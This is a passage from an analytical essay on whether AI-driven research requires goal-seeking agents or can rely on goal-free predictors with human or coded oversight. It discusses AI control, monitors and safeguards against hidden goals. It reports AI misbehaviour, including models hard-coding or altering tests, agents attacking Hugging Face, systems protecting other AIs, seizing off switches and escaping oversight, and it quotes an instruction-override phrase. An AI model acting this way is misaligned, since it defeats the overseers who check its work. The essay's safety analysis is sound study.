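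The agents that Kirgis and his co-authors studied fit the first part of this argument quite well, since they persisted and succeeded at engineering but did not persist in looking for a new approach and failed to find one.

But Soares's definition applies to a whole system, and the persistence could come from any part of it. Suppose a scaffold prompts a model every morning for the best way to reach a goal, given yesterday's setbacks, and carries out the answer. This system keeps returning to its target, so it wants something in Soares's sense. But the goal is in the scaffold, where an operator can delete it, so Soares's argument doesn't show that long tasks require a goal in the model's weights.

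A critical review of Soares's post objects instead that an AI system could want both to finish a task and to act with integrity, and that the second desire could be stronger. It also notes that people could choose not to build systems that pursue long-term goals by themselves, despite the economic pressure to build them.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument in terms of training. It claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by hard-coding the expected values or altering the tests. This is good evidence that rewarding a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat, but weaker evidence that effectiveness itself makes a system more driven, because there is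 no comparison with an equally capable model that had no such reward.

### Finding new concepts

In theoretical work, the main obstacle may be that nobody has thought of the right concept. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that finding new concepts requires reinforcement learning in which the rewarded actions are thoughts. He compares understanding a new field to winning a video game. A researcher has many possible moves at each point, such as looking for an analogy or checking whether a pattern generalises, and each move affects which ones are worth making next. The researcher may see early hints of success, but can often tell which moves were good only in hindsight. Byrnes concludes that the only reliable method is to try many things and learn which kinds of thought tend to work.

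Byrnes gives the example of an AI system that helps to invent microscopes. It might notice a connection between lenses and a branch of mathematics, and temporarily make understanding that mathematics a goal. It might then reread a textbook because it expects to learn something useful, and keep track of which of its habits of thought lead to progress. Byrnes thinks such a system would be dangerous by default, because it could plan and could work out that controlling its own off switch would help it keep improving its understanding.

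He also doubts that a fixed pipeline could avoid this by splitting the work into narrow tasks. In a former job designing new devices, he moved between algorithms, laser specifications and users' requirements, because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm. A component limited to lasers would not have found that solution. His other example is information entropy, the measure of uncertainty in Lindley's score for experiments, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Nobody could have assigned a pipeline the narrow task of inventing entropy, because describing the task would already have required the concept.

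This is a strong objection to pipelines in which people define every sub-task beforehand. It's weaker against Scientist AI, whose Explainer could propose any statement that might help answer a question. Bengio and colleagues compare the Explainer's statements to a chain of thought. If creative thought needs any agency, they would put that agency in the scaffold.

Byrnes and Bengio agree that a system may have to search through thoughts, but they disagree about what rewarding the useful ones would lead it to do. If the system is rewarded for scoring higher on a fixed set of questions, controlling its off switch doesn't raise its score. Byrnes worries that a system trained to seek understanding might still learn to plan beyond the question it is answering. He argues from analogy and his experience of research, so he can't establish how likely this is.

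### What reinforcement learning adds to reasoning

Experiments on language models offer some evidence about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the training rewarded a model only when a program confirmed its answer was correct.

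They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a particular problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model can improve on this measure for one attempt while getting worse for many. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
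|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The training has made the model far more reliable on problem A, but the model has lost its rare solutions to problem B.

Yue and colleagues repeatedly found that the trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. In one comparison of models with 32 billion weights, the original was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The original models could already produce the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training had mostly made those solutions more likely.

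A model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, which could have distorted these results, so Yue and his co-authors read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the original model had found a correct answer to 25 of these, and it had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25.

Training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model gave it new abilities. This somewhat supports the view that prediction is enough, because the weaker model learned by predicting a fixed text. But the stronger model may have gained its own abilities partly through reinforcement learning.

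Other researchers dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's abilities. Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that it does extend them if an attempt counts only when both its reasoning and its answer are correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also cites work in which longer, carefully controlled training enabled models to solve problems that the original model couldn't.

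Cai and his co-authors explain why ordinary training has trouble with the hardest problems. A common method generates a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward r with the group's average:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

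The proposed solution is to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, train it on a teacher's worked solutions to just 20 of them, and then apply reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems that five models with 7 or 8 billion weights solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by 0.5 points.

This shows that reinforcement learning can be part of a method that extends a model's abilities, but not that it can extend them alone, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found. No teacher already has the answer to an unsolved scientific problem, although a teacher could still help with related problems.

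Even if reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, this can matter a great deal for discovery, because a large enough difference in speed is in practice a difference in ability. A model that gets each step of a ten-step argument right 50% of the time will complete the argument about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about 35% of attempts. The weaker model may just need more computing power if Lean can check each attempt, but it is useless if each check takes a month of laboratory work.

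These experiments also used much smaller models than the ones now working on open problems. When GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture, Lean checked that the proof was correct, but that doesn't show which stage of training made the proof possible. To find out, researchers would have to test the version of the model from before reinforcement learning on the same problem with the same budget.

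### The same mathematics with different rewards

Bengio and his co-authors can't avoid the issue by rejecting reinforcement learning altogether, because the GFlowNet they would use to propose experiments is closely related to it. In 2023, Tiapkin and colleagues showed that training a GFlowNet is equivalent to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which also rewards a system for keeping its choices varied.

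The simplest case has only one choice. Let sᵢ be the score of experiment i, and pᵢ the probability that the generator proposes it. The generator's average reward, including the bonus for variety, is

$$\sum_i p_i \log s_i \;-\; \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The first sum rewards high scores, and subtracting the second adds the entropy of the choices. The total is highest when each probability is proportional to its score, as it is in a trained GFlowNet. With the earlier example's scores of 0.36, 0.30 and 0.005, that policy has a total reward of −0.41, compared with −1.02 for always proposing the first experiment. Multiplying the first sum by ten has the same effect on the best policy as raising every score to the tenth power.

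A GFlowNet usually builds each proposal in several steps, so it can reach the same experiment by more than one route. For example, suppose the generator can choose a drug and then a dose, or a dose and then a drug. Without a correction, it would propose the resulting experiment twice as often as an equally good one with only one route. Subtracting log 2 from the reward for each route corrects this. Tiapkin and colleagues' result covers any number of steps and routes.

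The same algorithm can therefore train a generator of informative experiments or an agent that tries to make money, depending on what the reward measures. Bengio and colleagues also judge training by what it rewards. They require consequence-invariant training, which excludes reinforcement learning that would give a model a preference about the future state of the world. They are wary of rewards for human approval too, because these teach a model to influence the people who judge it.

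Many real rewards fall between accuracy on fixed data and effects in the world. When a program compares a model's answer with an answer key, the reward depends only on the text and the key, and the model can't change the key. Most of the mathematical training that Yue and Cai studied used this kind of reward, so the gains in mathematical reasoning are poor evidence that a model has to learn from its effects on the world. A coding agent's reward, however, depends on the state of a computer after the agent has used it, so the agent may be able to earn the reward by altering the tests.

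Laboratory research is harder to classify because the results can only come from real experiments. But developers can still choose to reward a model either for predicting the result or for getting the result somebody wanted. A model rewarded for correctly predicting whether OTS167 stops cells without MELK from dividing gets no extra reward if the drug works, unlike a model rewarded for the drug's success. Rewarding predictions is safest when the model doesn't also choose the experiments, since it could otherwise earn easy rewards by choosing ones with obvious results.

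## The cost of leaving decisions to people and fixed code

Research with a model trained only on predictions might be slower than research with an agent, even if the model were as good a scientist as any agent. People would have to make the decisions that an agent makes for itself, and they usually take much longer than software does. The delay depends mainly on how much of a project these decisions take up.

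### A 100-hour project

Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole task becomes when only part of it speeds up:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here p is the share of the work that a machine takes over, and s is how many times faster the machine does it.

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours. A fixed pipeline does 80 hours of this work in 4 hours and leaves the other 20 hours of decisions and checks to people. The project now takes 24 hours, which is 4.2 times faster. A faster computer would help little, because the speed-up could not exceed 5 times even if the automated part took no time.

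If an autonomous agent takes over 95 of the 100 hours and works at the same speed as the pipeline, it finishes that work in 4.75 hours. People still do the other 5 hours, so the total is 9.75 hours, a speed-up of 10.3. The agent is no faster than the pipeline at any single step, but it spends much less time waiting for people.

Agents also fail more often when nobody steers them. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of failing, and each failure restarts the whole project, the agent needs two attempts on average. These take 19.5 hours, which is 5.1 times faster than people alone. The agent is faster on average than the pipeline as long as more than about 41% of its attempts succeed.

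This calculation assumes that people notice each failure immediately. If they need an extra 2.25 hours to check each attempt, the two attempts take 24 hours and the agent loses its advantage. Lean can check a proof without taking up anyone's time, but a careful reading of an unfamiliar research paper could easily take longer than 2.25 hours.

The comparison changes again if 60 of the 100 hours are spent waiting for cells to grow, which neither design can shorten. Suppose that each design automates the same proportion of the other 40 hours as before, so the pipeline leaves 8 hours to people and the agent leaves 2:

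| Project | Fixed pipeline | Agent that always succeeds | Agent that fails half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 24 hours (4.2×) | 9.75 hours (10.3×) | 19.5 hours (5.1×) |
| 60 hours of cell growth | 69.6 hours (1.4×) | 63.9 hours (1.6×) | 127.8 hours (0.8×) |

When cell growth is included, the reliable agent saves less than six hours compared with the pipeline, and the unreliable one is slower than people working without automation. An agent needs to succeed about 92% of the time to match the pipeline. But if someone catches the failures before the cells start growing, only the other 3.9 hours have to be repeated, and the expected time falls to 67.8 hours.

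Besides adding time, leaving decisions to people and fixed code may limit how many projects a laboratory finishes. A laboratory can grow many cultures at once, so its output may depend on how many projects its staff can oversee. A scientist with 40 hours a week could oversee 5 projects with the pipeline and 20 with the reliable agent. Even the agent that fails half the time would complete 10, though it would use twice as many cultures per result. An agent might therefore save little time on a single biology project but still let a laboratory with enough equipment finish many more projects.

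### Branwen's economic argument

Branwen uses Amdahl's law in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* to argue that competition will favour agents. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. The firm loses more by keeping the person as the program improves. At some point, it may prefer a program that is worse in several ways but much faster.

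Branwen also argues that people eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", each player works with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between the program's suggestions, and this still helped them win. From about 2007, he says, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. He adds that people who rarely make decisions lose the ability to check them, like drivers who follow a navigation system everywhere.

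His third reason is that customers want results. A driver wants to arrive, and good advice about the route is only a substitute. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many identical systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

Trading, chess and drone warfare, another of his examples, suit this argument unusually well because an opponent can immediately exploit a slow or bad decision. A scientific result seldom loses its value by arriving a day later, although a rival may publish first. Chess players could also count wins to tell when human advice had started to make play worse, but research has no comparable measure.

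Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a rough attempt to make this comparison for AI research. Staff found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed the company's models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

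Neither set is typical, but if every decision belonged to one of these two kinds, the model would win most comparisons only if more than about 68% of the researchers' decisions were detours, which seems unlikely for competent researchers. AI research may therefore resemble the middle period of advanced chess, when people still improved the result by choosing between a program's suggestions.

Under Amdahl's law, slow steps limit how much a project can be sped up, whether or not the system is an agent. Branwen's argument is therefore strongest against having a person approve every action, and much weaker against using ordinary code that makes the same decision in seconds. Suppose such code ran the first project in the way Bengio and colleagues propose, and the Predictor's checks doubled the time for the automated part, from 4.75 to 9.5 hours. The project would then take 14.5 hours, still much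 less than the 24 hours the pipeline takes. It is unclear, however, whether anyone can write code that covers as many decisions as the agent makes, and every decision the code doesn't cover goes back to a person or a model.

### Drexler's services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many limited systems could together make these decisions, an arrangement he calls comprehensive AI services. A service does one bounded kind of task with limited resources, such as translating a document or designing a molecule that binds to a given protein. Drexler argues that enough services could together do whatever a single superintelligent agent could do, including developing new services.

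Drexler's main example is AI research itself. He points out that developers improve AI through separate tasks, such as designing networks, preparing data, and training and testing models. Many earlier writers had instead imagined a machine that rewrites its own code to become more intelligent. Services could automate each of the developers' tasks, and progress on one could speed up the others, without any system having the goal of improving itself. Drexler doesn't think human oversight would slow this down much, because basic research on algorithms needs little supervision and people could concentrate on supervising the applications that affect the world.

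Drexler allows for agents with bounded jobs, since they can provide services, but he thinks people have no need for a unified agent that pursues broad goals over a long period. In the MELK case, one service could list explanations for the drug's effect, another could design the gene edits, and a third could analyse how the edited cells grew, all without needing goals beyond their own tasks.

Somebody has to divide the problem into tasks and change the division when a result makes it obsolete, which is also Byrnes's objection to fixed pipelines. Drexler argues that planning can be a service too, with some systems proposing plans, others criticising them, and people choosing among them. But choosing takes time. Ten handovers of two hours each would account for all 20 human hours in the pipeline example. If a model makes these choices throughout a long project instead, it starts to resemble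 the unified agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

Critics also expect one system trained on whole tasks to outperform a chain of specialised ones, because information gets lost at each handover. Developments since 2019 partly support this view, as companies now use a single language model for work that once seemed to need dozens of separate systems. But a broad model can still provide a bounded service if its scaffold gives it one limited task at a time, as AlphaEvolve's does.

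Services would also not prevent anyone from building an agent. Someone could connect a planning service to others that carry out the plans, and Drexler has since written that dangerous agents could emerge with relative ease in such a world. He hopes that people would already have comparably capable services to help them respond.

### How much people still decide

AI companies currently use agents for bounded tasks and mostly let people choose them. According to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, people make most of the decisions about what to do in a typical coding session, and Claude makes most of those about how to do it.

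In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

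The intervention figure is hard to convert into a speed-up because OpenAI doesn't say how long the interventions took. Suppose an agent takes 24 minutes to do a task that would take a person eight hours, a 20-fold speed-up. A five-minute correction reduces the speed-up to about 17-fold, and a two-hour repair reduces it to 3.3-fold. Waiting also adds time, so if the agent stops for input at six in the evening and gets none until morning, the task takes longer than it would have taken a person.

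Anthropic has published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborates, which means it does large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area.

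Anthropic produced the 26% figure itself from internal documents, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method for this and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. The figure also describes who leads the work, which is not the p in Amdahl's law, because a person who only supervises can still delay the work.

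Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August, already too many for people to approve one by one. At ten seconds per approval, the company would need about 17,000 people working full time. It instead uses automatic monitors, which pass about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. An automatic guardrail therefore looks much more practical than human approval, but only if it detects the dangerous cases.

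Large gains for individuals can also translate into smaller gains for their company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, which Anthropic's researchers used mostly as an assistant.

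METR considers these self-reports very weak evidence. But a 12-fold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be true. By Amdahl's law, speeding up about 55% of the work 12-fold and leaving the rest unchanged would double the overall speed. This is only an illustration, because improvement in a model's abilities is not the same quantity as work completed. Outsiders can't check much of METR's analysis. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

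### What happened to code review

Software companies have the best data on what happens when the automated part of a job speeds up and the human part doesn't. Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to use AI to double their merged pull requests.

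Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so the company's total volume of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving about twice as many changes per reviewer. The company mostly used software to handle the extra reviewing. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

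Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of changes that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total number of changes also grew, the number without a human reviewer's comment roughly quadrupled. Humans still approved about half of all changes without commenting.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up fixes. Much of the earlier human review may have added little, or the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures miss code that is merely hard to maintain. He and colleagues treat the results only as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. They attribute only part of the extra output to AI, which by their more cautious estimate raised each developer's output by a factor of 1.46. Spending on the main AI tool rose more than tenfold per change.

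*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between developers who see human review as the bottleneck and others who want a person to remain accountable at every step. One software company, StrongDM, forbids people to review its code.

### Where people set the pace

Human decisions are the main bottleneck where machines can produce and test work quickly but people still have to approve or select it. Software is the clearest case, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck in its own work. AI research is similar, except that experiments also compete for computing power. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

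In mathematics, people slow research mainly when proofs have no formal version, because reading hundreds of ordinary manuscripts can take experts months. In computer security, the delay has moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks, and that defenders now struggle to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them.

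Much of biology and medicine is limited instead by how long experiments take. Cells divide at their own rate, and no amount of intelligence can reveal today what a drug does to people who take it for thirty years. Better choices could reduce the number of experiments, but scientists can make those choices with a predictor and a formula. Letting an agent decide without them would save only the hours they spend deciding, which hardly matter in a long trial.

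Agents would also save little time in fields where results can be scored quickly and automatically. AlphaEvolve's search loop, for example, has no human step for an agent to remove, so people limit the speed of the work only before and after the search.

### When competition favours agents

Agents can win customers even where a pipeline would do the job, because they are easier to set up. An agent can start on a new kind of project from a paragraph of instructions, whereas a programmer must first write a pipeline. If that takes 40 hours, the first 24-hour project takes 64 hours in total. Spread over a hundred similar projects, those 40 hours add only 24 minutes to each. Competition should therefore favour agents for varied, one-off research and fixed pipelines for routine work, where reliability matters more.

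The effect of competition also depends on who bears the losses from mistakes. A drug company that repeats a failed cell experiment loses its own time and materials, so it has a reason to prefer the more reliable system. But if an agent damages someone else's computers to finish a task sooner, the company running it may keep the benefit and bear only part of the loss. Competition can then favor the agent even though it is worse for society as a whole. Branwen's exceptions for regulation and rare disasters matter most in these cases.

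AI companies say they feel this pressure. Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that one company stopping alone would achieve much less. Still, companies do sometimes accept delays. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When it later restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, the computing power for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but greater use of other models offset about 85% of the reduction. A similar limit on agents might likewise shift research towards a safer type of system, if one were available and good enough.

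The code-review case suggests that companies can hand decisions to machines without ever comparing them with human reviewers. The company that He and colleagues studied had set a target for merged changes but none for careful reading, so careful review declined as the number of changes grew. A law requiring human approval might not have prevented this, because an approval without comment would satisfy it.

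## Whether a predictor stays free of goals

Replacing human approval with code that consults a predictor makes research safer only if the predictor has no goals. A predictor trained purely for accuracy might still acquire goals, or have the same effects as a predictor with goals. Bengio and his co-authors propose a safeguard against each way this could happen, but some safeguards are much stronger than others.

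### Imitating goal-seeking authors

A language model trained on human text may learn to write like someone who wants to persuade others or protect themselves. Lu and Bengio suggest this could explain some misbehaviour that doesn't help with a user's task, such as AI systems breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. LawZero adds that, according to Anthropic, training on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes a model more likely to behave that way.

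Contextualization should prevent this, because the Predictor learns to explain why a person lied rather than to produce the next lie. The Predictor should also be harder to manipulate, since it would treat an instruction to ignore all previous instructions only as evidence that somebody wrote those words.

This protection doesn't cover a user who turns the Predictor back into an ordinary language model by asking it for next-word probabilities. The resulting text would again resemble the work of authors with goals, even if the Predictor had none. The protection also depends on training the Predictor from scratch, but in 2025 Bengio and colleagues planned to build their first guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. They accepted that short-term steps might offer weaker assurances.

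*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and co-authors, describes a related danger. Suppose a user asks a predictor to complete a paper, dated 2040, that announces a cure for pancreatic cancer. The predictor might expect AI systems to write most papers by then, and some of those systems to have harmful aims. An accurate prediction could therefore be a malicious system's paper, with a treatment that secretly does harm. Hubinger and his co-authors suggest describing to the predictor a situation in which a human is the most likely author, such as a world where AI development had stopped. This gets harder as users ask for work further beyond human ability, because a human becomes a less plausible author. They still think predictive models are the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman abilities from AI.

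Scientist AI avoids much of this problem if users ask whether a treatment works instead of what somebody would write about it. A malicious paper would then be one more claim to assess. The problem returns if a scaffold prompts it to predict what an expert would write or do, and acts on the answer.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor may also influence the events it predicts, because its forecasts can change what people do. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can guarantee an accurate prediction by forecasting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

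Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing this year if its customers stay calm, and a 95% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. They will rush if a trusted predictor publishes a probability above 50%. A published forecast of either 20% or 95% would therefore be accurate. If developers scored published forecasts against what happened next, using a logarithmic penalty, the average penalty would be 0.72 bits for the 20% forecast and 0.29 bits for the 95% forecast. Training would favour the 95% forecast, which makes the bank much more likely to fail, because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

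Bengio and colleagues therefore don't train the Predictor on the results of its own published forecasts. It would instead learn to separately estimate how likely the bank is to fail if the scaffold publishes 20% and how likely if it publishes 95%. The scaffold would then use written rules to choose between the two accurate forecasts, for example preferring the one that leads to less harm. If publishing any number would make that number wrong, the scaffold could choose the one with the smallest error.

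Another option, from the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, is to ask a counterfactual question, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system deleted its answer before anyone read it. In that case the answer has no effect, so a predictor can't make it more accurate by influencing events. But the answer may be wrong once somebody publishes it. In the earlier drug-shortage example, the counterfactual answer is 20%, but publishing it raises the real chance to 30%. Counterfactual questions therefore work best for subjects like chemistry, where publishing a prediction doesn't change the result.

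The imagined situation must also be consistent with the data. A conditional probability is the probability that the answer and the condition are both true, divided by the probability of the condition. If the data rule out the condition, this becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. A hidden goal-seeking process could then choose answers for their effects. Bengio and colleagues would try to exclude such questions and have a second copy of Scientist AI check whether revealing an answer would cause harm.

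### Training that ignores consequences

A goal-seeking process could arise inside the network even if nobody intended it. To predict people well, a network probably has to represent how they plan, and it might start using the same mechanism to choose its own answers. Such a process could give accurate answers throughout training and misleading ones later.

The main safeguard against this is consequence-invariant training, in which no part of training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause or what anyone expects them to cause. Developers fix the data before training starts and judge the Predictor only by how well it matches the posterior for those data. It can still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers, as in the bank example, but training doesn't reward it for bringing them about.

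Developers can train a new Predictor on later events, but they can't use those events to decide which Predictor to keep. For example, they could train the next version on hospital records so that it learns which drugs work, but they could not run two versions in different hospitals and keep the one whose patients did better. Companies would find this rule demanding, because they would normally keep the version their customers preferred. Over many versions, choosing this way would amount to training the Predictor for approval.

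Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them wherever they appear in the Predictor's questions and answers must not change how training treats the Predictor. A training process that favoured Predictors for bringing about one of these futures would violate this rule.

One example is a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor forecasts a probability between 25% and 75% for a move to the right, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor could therefore steer the counter towards +5 by forecasting 75% when the counter is below +5 and 25% when it is above. But left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at −3 must forecast 25% at +3, which pushes the counter away from +5.

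The same symmetry still allows a predictor to steer the counter towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist in the real world and can be expressed in the Predictor's questions. Bengio and colleagues have not analysed this. They prove that the exact posterior has the required symmetry, but a trained Predictor only approximates the posterior, so its errors can break the symmetry even if its training never favoured one future over another.

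The Predictor also has no memory between calls, so it would give the same answer to the same question every time. This makes it harder for a hidden process to carry out a plan over several answers. But questions in research often include earlier results. The Predictor needs these to estimate whether a drug acts on PBK or CDK11, for example, and they may reveal which experiments it recommended. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a hidden agent could work out its situation from the question. They suggest leaving out any mention of the AI system or, if that isn't possible, asking about a world from which the system is disconnected.

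The Explainer provides another check, because the reasons given for an answer might reveal a goal-seeking process. However, Bengio and colleagues accept that a network may contain knowledge it can't express in words, and that their design only partly solves this problem.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives an upper limit on that probability. Designers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers.

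The limit depends on two numbers. Networks start with random weights, and each has some training loss, which measures how far its answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss among these random networks. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share at any level. Then, at every stage of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

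At each level of loss, the dangerous share before training is at most R, and the share after training is at most C times that. The share after training is therefore at most C × R at every level, and so is its average over all levels.

How much the inequality guarantees depends mostly on the size of C. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. With the same R, the limit is one in ten if C is 100 million. If C is a billion, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. The theorem requires C to be finite, but it doesn't show that C is small.

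Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. In their example, a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 important replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors at a given loss would make any particular one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

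Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same weights produce every answer. Suppose one Predictor in a million misunderstands how people become dependent on a chatbot. That misunderstanding might lead it to wrongly approve all 10,000 replies, so R would be at least about one in a million. That is far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, and a C of 100,000 would raise the limit to one in ten.

The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariant training. If no training signal favours dangerous Predictors, their share can rise only if they happen to have other features that training does favour. Planning could be such a feature. Suppose training nearly always produces networks that can represent plans, because this helps them predict people, and dangerous Predictors are 100,000 times as common among such networks as among all random networks with the same loss. C would then be close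 to 100,000 or higher, even though nobody had rewarded harm. If R is one in a billion, the limit would be at least about one in 10,000.

Nobody can currently calculate R or C. Bengio and colleagues suggest training Predictors from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many with similar losses would refute the claim that they are rare. If researchers trained 1,000 Predictors and found none dangerous, however, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 0.3%. Even that conclusion assumes they could recognise a dangerous Predictor.

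A simpler argument also applies to a Predictor with unlimited computing power. It would match the posterior exactly, so C and R would no longer matter. But developers would still have to assume that the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, and small risks can accumulate. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the odds of harm by no more than 0.1%. If 10,000 answers each raised the odds by that much and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. A real system would therefore need to limit total risk as well as the risk of each answer.

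The bound does not cover misuse, the safety of agentic scaffolds, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also excludes interactions between several Predictors and data that someone has deliberately selected to cause harm. Honest mistakes could matter a great deal in research. For example, a Predictor with little data about a modified virus might wrongly predict that it is unlikely to spread between people, and a laboratory acting on that single answer could cause a disaster.

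### Agents hidden in the theories

A predictor that considers every possible theory will consider some that contain agents. In a 2016 essay, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examined a prior that gives weight to every computer program and favours short ones. Some short programs describe a whole universe with simple laws, where intelligent beings might evolve. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere was using such a prior to make predictions, and try to influence those predictions. They would make their universe output exactly the data that person had seen, which would give their program a high posterior probability. Then, at an important moment, they could output a false prediction that served their goals.

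This follows from treating every program as a possible theory, though it sounds fantastical. It doesn't require a flaw in training, because the goals belong to one of the theories, and even a perfect copy of the posterior would include that theory.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden agent makes a theory longer. If describing the agent takes 10 extra bits, the theory's prior probability falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an elaborate agent would probably need many more bits. They add that planning uses computing power, which a network with limited computing power needs for accurate predictions. They say this threat needs more research.

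The first reply is quite strong against a single theory that copies an honest one until the critical moment. The two theories fit all past data equally well, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 against the dishonest one. Since the Predictor averages over theories, the dishonest one could shift a probability by only about 0.1 percentage points. But there are 1,024 ways to fill 10 bits. If 100 of them described agents with the same aim, those theories together would have nearly a tenth of the honest theory's weight.

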